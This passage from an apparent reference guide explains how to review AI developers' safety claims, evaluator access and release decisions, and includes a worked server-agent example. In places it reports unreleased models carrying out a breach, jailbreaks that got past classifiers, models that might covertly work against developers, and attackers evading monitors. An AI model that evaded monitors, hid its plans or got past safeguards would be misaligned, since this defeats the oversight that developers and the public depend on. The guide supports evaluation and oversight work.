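| "We can stop it and restore the servers." | A report of a drill | Attending an unannounced drill, and attacking the monitoring |
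| "These are all the results." | The results the company chose to publish | A record of every test run, including abandoned ones |

The first answer is the easiest to settle. An engineer can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, a short string that changes if any number in the file changes. If the testers' file and the file on the customers' servers have the same fingerprint, the weights are the same. The reviewer should also compare the instructions and tools, which can make an agent more capable without any change to the weights.

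A reader without access to both files has to rely on the developer's statements. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about their safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and the final launch candidates. Sharing both is good practice, but an outsider cannot confirm from the statement that the model OpenAI launched was one of those candidates.

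Honest developers can be wrong about their own training. Anthropic, for example, had to revise its account of Claude Opus 4's training after METR asked for details. Even a reviewer who trusts the company completely has a reason to ask for the records.

Missing results are harder to notice. Suppose the server agent has a 70% chance of passing any given safety test. If the reviewer picks 12 tests in advance, the agent has only about a 1.4% chance of passing them all (0.7¹²). But if the developer runs 20 tests and publishes only 12 of the passes, there is an 89% chance that the agent will pass at least the 12 needed. Both reports would show 12 out of 12. The reviewer can prevent this by agreeing on the tests before anyone runs them, and by checking the published results against the developer's computing records, which should also show the unpublished runs.

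A summary can mislead even if it includes every test. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, and only someone with both versions could have known about the omission.

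### Levels of access

| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | How the product responds to the requests tried, and how easily users get around its refusals | What the model could do if it never refused |
| Versions without safeguards, with visible reasoning | Dangerous skills that refusals hide, and plans the model writes down | Plans it does not write down, or how the company uses it |
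| Internal documents and records | Training history, permissions, unpublished results and known incidents | Anything nobody recorded, or whether staff follow the written rules |
| Staff | Unwritten habits, disagreements and places to look for problems | Facts that staff do not know or will not share |
| Model weights, with the means to train them | Whether further training brings out hidden ability | How the company runs the system |

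A reviewer with the access described in a lower row of this table does not automatically get what the rows above provide. Someone with the server agent's weights could retrain it for weeks to test its hacking skill and still not know that an engineer had left an administrator's password in a log file. An interviewer might learn about the password in ten minutes but learn nothing about the agent's hacking skill.

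Evaluators have sometimes had several kinds of access at once. For an exercise that METR ran in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public risk report and on a draft of the company's internal review. Internal reviews are especially useful to request because the company's staff may already have marked the weak points.

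Auditors' access largely determines which of the four assurance levels an audit can reach. The Decoder describes the first level as limited outside testing with restricted access to models, and the fourth as "treaty-grade". Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start with first-level audits, and those with the most advanced models to reach the second level soon. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The embedded assessments that began in late 2026 are a step towards that level, but none could rule out deliberate deception by the company, which would require a fourth-level audit.

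### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had started. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

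METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories it set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

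These terms are narrower than those for METR's largest assessment so far, published on 5 November, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For that report, METR had to let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, saying it could help competitors speed up their own work. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

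That table is worth copying because a reader who knows that a conclusion depends on a particular kind of hidden evidence can at least judge how much trust it requires. It is too early to know whether the October terms will lead to fewer redactions. METR most needs evidence about how fast a company's models are improving, but that is also the evidence a competitor would most like to see, and much of it may fall within the permitted categories.

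### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a separate task, so none has a general view of the company. OpenAI's protocols include responsible disclosure periods, during which assessors may have to delay publishing a finding.

| Assessor | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
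| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, on whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | Researchers who analyse models' internal activity, to help monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
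| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A test of its monitoring is preliminarily agreed | Independent publication, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Editorial control, but nothing about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |

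Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. They can read selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents and the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

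The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most important restriction. If Transluce found that an internal-only model was as dangerous as the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach, the committee would learn about it, but Transluce could not tell the public.

Reviewers may also face limits on publishing what staff tell them. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms. Suppose an assessor of the server agent worked under this rule, and a night-shift engineer mentioned that the stop button needs a password only the day shift has. The assessor could publish this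 after trying the button at night. But if the engineer mentioned that a manager had cancelled an awkward test, the assessor might have no way to check, and could then publish the story only if the developer confirmed it.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no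 standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The critics are right about the promise, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But the assessors will see much more than they would through a remote connection, and the arrangement is voluntary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. When assessors explain these, readers can discount conclusions where access was poor. A reviewer negotiating with the server agent's developer should insist on the same right, even if it means getting less access.

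### Independence and money

The EU Code of Practice requires qualified outside evaluators to test a model alongside the developer's own staff unless, for example, the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found nobody suitable. Broadly, the code treats evaluators as independent if they are free from the developer's control and do not depend on it financially, operationally or through its management. Anthropic uses a similar test and adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company.

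METR meets the financial part of this test. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), it takes no payment from Anthropic and refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the AI Security Institute (AISI). It does accept free use of Anthropic's models for its work there. Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

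Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself described pooled or government funding as better when it announced the arrangement. Payment gives an evaluator a reason to avoid losing the client, though it does not by itself make the evaluator worthless, since companies have long paid their financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of all financial relationships, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move in either direction between an AI company and an auditor.

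A reviewer that refuses payment can still have other ties to the developer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

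The last objection is the most serious because it would apply to any evaluator. Bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares METR's staff, have legal powers that a bank cannot cancel. METR's record counts somewhat in its favour, since it has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning and kept its access. A harsher finding shortly before an important launch would be a better test of both organisations.

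Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations over these agreements, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reviewers should therefore read the signed terms before relying on a public promise.

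### How long a review takes

METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It addressed only one question and included about fifteen interviews with staff. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about 17 person-weeks, even though the reviewers had no private documents to read.

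Evaluators usually get much less time before a release. The EU code suggests a minimum of 20 business days, or about four weeks. Two people could do eight person-weeks of work in that time, less than a third of what METR's assessment needed. A team of seven could in theory do all of it, but adding people doesn't speed up every step. Someone has to read the documents before the team knows which employees to interview, and those employees are busy preparing for the launch.

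A short review usually makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is, because rushed testers are more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it had less time than for an earlier model. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. A developer that sets both the launch date and the start of testing can cause this underestimate without meaning to.

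Starting earlier would help. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, but an early version may differ from the one customers get. The server agent's reviewer could therefore divide the work. Training records, permissions, staff interviews and off-switch drills change slowly, so the reviewer could begin on them three months before the launch and keep the last four weeks for tests that need the final version.

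An early start also covers dangers that arise during development, such as the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the breach.

### American and British testers

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI had usually tested such models before release. According to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), however, the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official justified it by saying that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with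 every new frontier model".

Washington's request cannot easily explain everything, because two weeks earlier Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI. British testing is voluntary, so a company can refuse without a request from Washington.

The models were already on sale when Politico reported the request on 24 September. If AISI received them afterwards, its tests came too late to affect the release. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared. AISI's results from 2 December include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the dispute did not stop the institute from testing OpenAI's models altogether. The results are weak evidence about whether AISI had early access, because anyone can test a model once it is public.

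The order of testing matters because time is short. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before launch, and the Americans test first and use all 30 days the executive order allows them, Britain's AISI gets five. The public may also learn less about the model, because AISI publishes many of its results while the American benchmarks are classified. The US government has a legitimate interest in being first to learn about a dangerous capability in an American product, but it could serve that interest and still share its findings with AISI or let the two tests overlap.

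A reviewer should ask the server agent's developer which government tests had been completed by the day of the decision, and on which version. A company could truthfully say "We work with AISI" before giving the institute the model in question.

### Why developers limit access, and the replies

Security is one reason reviewers cannot check the developer's answers. Every evaluator that holds a copy of a model's weights or a list of its weaknesses gives thieves another target, and evaluators are usually much smaller than the companies they evaluate. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and run up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

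Having evaluators work in a secure facility, on the developer's premises and devices, removes much of this risk because the weights never leave the building. But the developer can then watch what they do. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams at work. An observer could prevent leaks, but an engineer might be less willing to describe a cancelled test with a colleague from the legal department in the room. For the server agent, a reasonable compromise would be to record what the evaluators copy or take away and keep their conversations private.

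Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a company's most valuable secrets can also be the best evidence about risk. The amount of computing power used in a training run, for example, helps an evaluator predict the next model's abilities, but would also help a competitor copy it. Companies also worry that evaluators will take such information to a rival. Reuters mentions a proposal to stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but qualified evaluators are scarce, and those who have worked inside several companies are best placed to recognise unusually poor practice.

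Other findings would be dangerous no matter who had them. A working method for bypassing the server agent's safeguards would help intruders at all 4,000 customers until the developer fixed the flaw, so few people would argue for publishing it immediately.

Brundage and colleagues propose controlled disclosure for all three problems. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise records that no outsider may see. The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and the public would get a redacted one. If the auditors suspect the AI itself, they would need to compare a sample of its summaries with the originals.

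Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that this borrows too much from accounting. Financial auditors check a company's books against settled rules. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so two experts can draw opposite conclusions from the same private evidence. METR and Anthropic found that much of the redacted evidence in the November report had several plausible interpretations. When the experts are unsure, a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for evidence that many researchers can debate.

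Cotra's argument is strong for test methods, failed tests and the reasoning behind a conclusion, because publishing these would help the whole field improve. It is much weaker for attack methods and for training details that would speed up competitors, since faster competition could increase the risk. A company that wants to redact something should have to say which of these harms publishing it would cause. "Confidential" is too broad a reason, because almost everything inside a company is confidential.

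### Answers that no access can settle

Even if the server agent's developer gave the reviewer a year to examine all the weights and records and question any employee, some of the reviewer's questions would still have no answer.

Reviewers cannot fully check a developer's answers about rare behaviour. An agent might do harm only when a certain type of server, a certain error and a certain phrase in its instructions occur together. If five features of a job matter and each can take 100 values, there are 10 billion combinations. At 10 million practice actions a day, trying each one once would take almost three years. Access to the model's weights does not solve this, because nobody can yet read them and list everything that would make the model misbehave.

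Reviewers also cannot check the developer's answers about how the agent will be used after release. The 4,000 customers will connect the agent to software that does not exist yet and give it jobs that neither they nor the developer has thought of. The developer can show the reviewer its forecasts and contracts, but not what customers will do.

The developer's future conduct is just as uncertain. A manager can sincerely promise to keep the limit of 50 copies per customer, and six months later a new manager can raise it to win a contract. An assessor with complete access could confirm that the limit is in force today and that nobody plans to change it, but could not learn from any record or interview what the new manager will decide.

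## Turning the answers into a release decision

The server agent's reviewer has watched someone use the off switch, knows about the agent's training only from the developer, and cannot find anyone who knows how the agent would behave in a hospital. A manager still has to decide by a set date whether to release it. The decision will be better if the reviewer records how well supported each answer is and settles in advance which answers would stop the release.

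### Grading the answers

No common scale exists for this. The four grades below are this reference's own working aid.

- Checked: someone independent of the team that built the system confirmed the answer with a test or from original records, on the version and in the setting that the decision covers.
- Partly checked: the confirmation covers only part of the answer, or a somewhat different version or setting.
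- Asserted only: the developer has answered, and nobody else has confirmed it.
- Unknown: nobody has an answer, or the developer has one and won't share it.

A grade records how well supported an answer is, and a well-supported answer can still be a reason to refuse release. For example, reviewers may have checked that stopping the agent at night takes 35 minutes and decide that this is too slow. Each grade also needs a date and the model's version number. If the developer changes the model, a checked answer about the old version is only an assertion about the new one.

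On this scale, a careful in-house test gets the same grade as a guess until someone outside the team looks at it, which is hard on honest developers. However, a developer can usually improve the grade with little effort by handing over the raw logs.

### What to do with an unknown

Reviewers should not count an unknown answer as low risk, which can happen on Canada's questionnaire. An unknown answer reflects a gap in the reviewer's knowledge and is not, by itself, evidence about the system.

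A missing answer may even be a bad sign if the developer could have given one. Suppose one developer in five has no working off switch, 90% of those with a switch demonstrate it to the reviewer, and 40% of those without one admit it. When a developer gives no answer, the chance that it has no working switch is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 60%, three times the initial 20%. Treating unknowns as low risk also gives developers a reason not to run a test they might fail.

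When a question is still open, the reviewer can assume the worst plausible answer and see whether the release decision changes. If it doesn't, the question can stay open. Otherwise, the developer has to find the answer or narrow the release until the answer no longer matters. For example, nobody knows how the server agent would behave in a hospital, but the developer can decline to sell it to hospitals. This rule is more workable than a strict form of the precautionary principle, which the European Commission's code includes for cases where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Taken to its limit, that principle would stop every release, because some questions can't be settled with any amount of access.

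### How the three questions interact

Weak evidence matters most when a system is highly capable, has wide influence and could do irreversible harm. For example, the server agent's developer asserts that training never taught the agent to hide its plans. Suppose the reviewer sees a 5% chance that this is wrong and that the agent would then wipe every server it manages. Restoring the developer's own 500 servers would cost about $100,000, so the expected loss is $5,000. If the same failure hit 4,000 firms of that size at once, the cost would be $400 million and the expected loss $20 million. Paying $60,000 for an outside check of the training records would be good value only in the second case.

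This arithmetic works badly for irreversible harm, because a hospital cannot make up for a patient's death with nine good outcomes elsewhere. For such harm, a firm limit is safer than an expected value. The arithmetic can also lead a reviewer to dismiss the risk from a system with little skill. Low capability is reassuring about deliberate attacks but much less so about accidents, since Knight Capital's trading software caused a disaster without any intelligence.

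### Scores and stopping conditions

Many organisations turn answers into points and average them, which can hide a serious failure. Suppose a reviewer scores each of eight answers out of 10, and the pass mark is an average of 7. Seven answers get 9, and the eighth gets 0 because the agent can delete the backups. The average is 7.9, which passes comfortably. An agent that scored 7.5 on everything would rank lower, although none of its answers would be alarming. Doubling the weight of the backup question lowers the first agent's average only to 7.0, which still passes.

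A *stopping condition* is a result that rules out a release regardless of the other answers, such as "the agent can delete a backup". According to METR, nine of the twelve company policies in force in December 2025 had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

Stopping conditions have their own faults. Luck could easily explain why one agent fails for taking over a practice network once in 60 attempts while another passes because it never does. A system can also pass every condition narrowly and still be too dangerous overall. If ten independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10%. The EU code deals with this by requiring developers to find both each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable. Developers can give their estimates as scores or in a matrix, but a good score on cyberattack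 cannot compensate for an unacceptable one on biological weapons.

Fixed thresholds are also hard to apply once the tests can no longer measure a model's full ability. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, which left the company with performance trends it called highly noisy and reports from its own staff that it called subjective. Anthropic's rewritten policy puts more emphasis on an overall assessment of risk, though the company must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold. An overall assessment can include evidence that a threshold leaves out, but it is also easier to skew toward release when a launch is close.

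The best arrangement is probably to write down a few stopping conditions before the tests begin and use scores for everything else. Scores help rank problems that are all tolerable, for example when choosing which of five faults the engineers should fix first.

### The safety margin

Developers that sign the EU code must leave a *safety margin* between the risk they estimate and the risk they would accept. The code gives no figure. The margin has to be appropriate for the risk and allow for three kinds of error or change:

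- The danger may grow after the assessment, for example because the model improves.
- The assessment may be wrong, because testers did not bring out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail, because somebody gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

A reviewer might apply this to the server agent as follows, using invented numbers. The developer will accept a success rate of at most 1% for attacks that use the agent. The 60 failed attempts are consistent with a rate of up to 5%, and a monitor stops 95% of the attacks that would otherwise work. The remaining rate is at most 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, a quarter of the limit.

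The reviewer then adds the allowances. A newer model version might double the 5% to 10%. Better elicitation might have raised that by half, to 15%. Attackers might learn to avoid the monitor, so that it stops only 90%. The result is 10% of 15%, or 1.5%, and the agent fails. If the developer promises not to change the model version, the reviewer can drop the doubling, which lowers the result to 0.75%, and the agent passes only as long as the developer keeps that promise.

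Anthropic also uses "safety margin" in a different sense. Its public models have *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests and block dangerous ones. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the safety margin is the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that someone whose request falls just outside the blocked range still gets nothing dangerous. A reviewer told that a product has a large safety margin should ask which sense the developer means.

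### The options

| Option | When it fits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release | No stopping condition applies, and no unknown could change the decision | Customers find uses that nobody tested |
| Staged release | Harm would be repairable and would appear within one stage | Slow harms and rare shared faults |
| Restricted access | An ability is useful to some people and dangerous in other hands | Stolen accounts, and mistakes by trusted users |
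| Internal use only | The developer can watch the system more closely than customers could | Damage to the developer's own systems, with few outsiders watching |
| Delay | A particular test or repair would settle the matter | Pressure to launch before the work is done |
| Refusal | A stopping condition applies and no available safeguard removes the danger | Another developer releases something similar |

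Under the EU code, a decision not to release a model need not be permanent. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable, or can foresee that it soon will be, must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must then add safeguards and assess the risk again.

### Four real decisions

Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before using a model widely inside the company. Internal use began on 24 February. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic chose restricted access in April 2026.

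Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, since the company had concluded under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low. The decision therefore depended on managers' judgement, which seems to have been good on this occasion but is a weaker protection than a written rule. Anthropic openly acknowledged that it had found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model, and that it was not confident it had found them all. In its account of the decision, it did not say what level of hacking skill would make it hold back another model.

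Less than three months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Fable 5 still had the dangerous abilities, and the case for releasing it depended on new safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

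On the scale above, the evidence for these safeguards was partly checked. Anthropic reported that outside hackers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. In another test, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody was trying to evade them. In the announcement, Anthropic calls the safeguards robust enough for general release but does not name a result that would have postponed it.

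Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew a hidden limit on using the model for AI research after researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage". A tester who doesn't know about a hidden limit may mistake it for a lack of ability, so reviewers should ask for a list of all restrictions, including those that customers cannot see.

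Moonshot, a Chinese company, could not rely on classifiers for Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. It removed hacking material from the model's training instead. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's scores on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
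| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The new model scored 47.7 points higher than its predecessor, and would have scored 57.2 points higher without the cuts. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement, but the released model was still far better at hacking than the one before it.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow*, 2026). If "absolute" includes closed models, a developer could meet this standard by publishing anything slightly weaker than the best closed model. On 8 December, about a month after the weights came out, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach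 Mythos 5's level on the institute's new practice networks. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported that the model refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

AISI's test of K3.1 Pro would have been more useful before Moonshot published the model's weights. British and American testers wrote their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) while the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor, were still unpublished. Neither Moonshot's scores nor AISI's test of the unmodified K3.1 Pro shows how much of the missing skill someone could restore by retraining the model.

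By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest models at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some favoured keeping future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

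Anthropic's reply is correct but incomplete. Unreleased models did carry out the Hugging Face breach, but restricting a model to internal use keeps it away from malicious customers, which is sensible when misuse is the main danger. It helps much less when the danger is that the model will act on its own, and it leaves fewer outsiders able to notice. The sources are anonymous, so the public cannot tell how many employees share these fears or which test results the fears are based on.

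### When to review again

Fable 5 needed a new review within three days. Amazon researchers had found a way to make it identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

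Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, because much weaker models could find the same flaws. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the order "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The episode also suggests asking before release whether the developer can withdraw a system from some users without cutting off the rest. The server agent's developer, for example, should be able to switch it off at every bank without leaving other customers' servers unattended.

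A reviewer should turn the EU code's general reasons for updating an assessment into events that somebody can recognise. For the server agent, these could be:

- a new model version, tool or permission, including one that a customer adds;
- more than 50 copies at any firm;
- a first customer in a field where failure could endanger lives;
- an incident or near miss, at this company or at another with a similar agent;
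- a published method for getting past the safeguards;
- a drill in which staff take more than ten minutes to stop the agent;
- the date on which the test results expire.

For each event, the developer should name the person who watches for it and decide what happens to the agent while the review is under way. Otherwise, the agent will probably keep running on the old approval.

Some events need a faster response than others. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It covers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because it adds little to what existing tools can do. Scores work well here because the aim is to decide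 which problem to fix first.

### The server agent from start to finish

The numbers in this case are illustrative. The developer wants to give 50 copies of release candidate 4 write access to 500 of its own servers for four months, starting on 1 December. The sale to 4,000 firms will be a separate decision. The reviewer excludes the servers that hold training data, because nobody has tested whether the agent could alter the data unnoticed.

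Before testing starts, the reviewer and a senior manager sign four stopping conditions. The manager will refuse release if the agent takes over the practice network in any of 60 attempts, if it can change or delete a backup, or if staff need more than ten minutes to stop every copy, day or night. The manager will also refuse any use in which a failure could endanger lives and an important answer is unknown.

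In the first round, the reviewer logs in with the agent's permissions, finds an administrator's password in an old log file and uses it to delete a practice backup. Every other result is acceptable, but the manager delays the start by a week. The developer changes the password and moves the backups to a separate account, and the reviewer's second attempt fails. The table shows the position on 8 December.

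| Question | Evidence | Grade | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it take over a network? | An outside tester saw no takeover in 60 attempts; the true rate could still be 5% | Checked | Same model and tools; new test by 1 March | Allow |
| Did training teach it to hide its plans? | The developer's statement | Asserted only | A separate program rejects any command that restarts more than one server | Allow in-house; check training records before a sale |
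| Do 50 copies work together safely? | Ten runs on one practice network | Partly checked | At most 50 copies; no shared update channel | Allow |
| Can customer records get out? | The gateway stopped 1,000 plain and 1,000 encrypted records | Checked | All traffic goes through the gateway | Allow |
| Can it harm the backups? | The reviewer deleted one, then failed to after the repair | Checked | Backups stay in a separate account | Allow after a week's delay |
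| Can staff stop it? | Unannounced drills took four minutes by day and six at night | Checked | A drill every month | Allow |
| Can staff restore the servers? | They restored 30 in four hours; nobody has tried 500 | Partly checked | It works on at most 30 servers in any four hours | Allow |
| What if it fails in a hospital? | None | Unknown | No hospital customers | Refuse |

The manager approves internal use until 8 April. The weakest answer in the approved part concerns training, and the manager accepts it because the company owns the servers and staff can restore them. Because use is limited to 30 servers, staff should be able to repair an afternoon's damage in about an afternoon, provided that somebody notices it in time.

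The agent will need another review before it is sold, with access to the training records and a test in which agents from two firms share a cloud server. If the agent passes, sales will start with 400 firms and 20,000 copies, none of them in hospitals. The developer will not publish the weights unless a team has tried to retrain the model for attacks.

In the sixth week, an engineer gives the agent a web browser to look up error messages. A new tool requires a review, so the agent goes back to read-only access that evening. The outside tester repeats the 60 attempts with the browser, and this time the agent takes over the practice network twice. The manager rejects the browser, and the engineer removes it. Once the reviewer confirms that the agent's tools match the December list, the agent gets its write access back.
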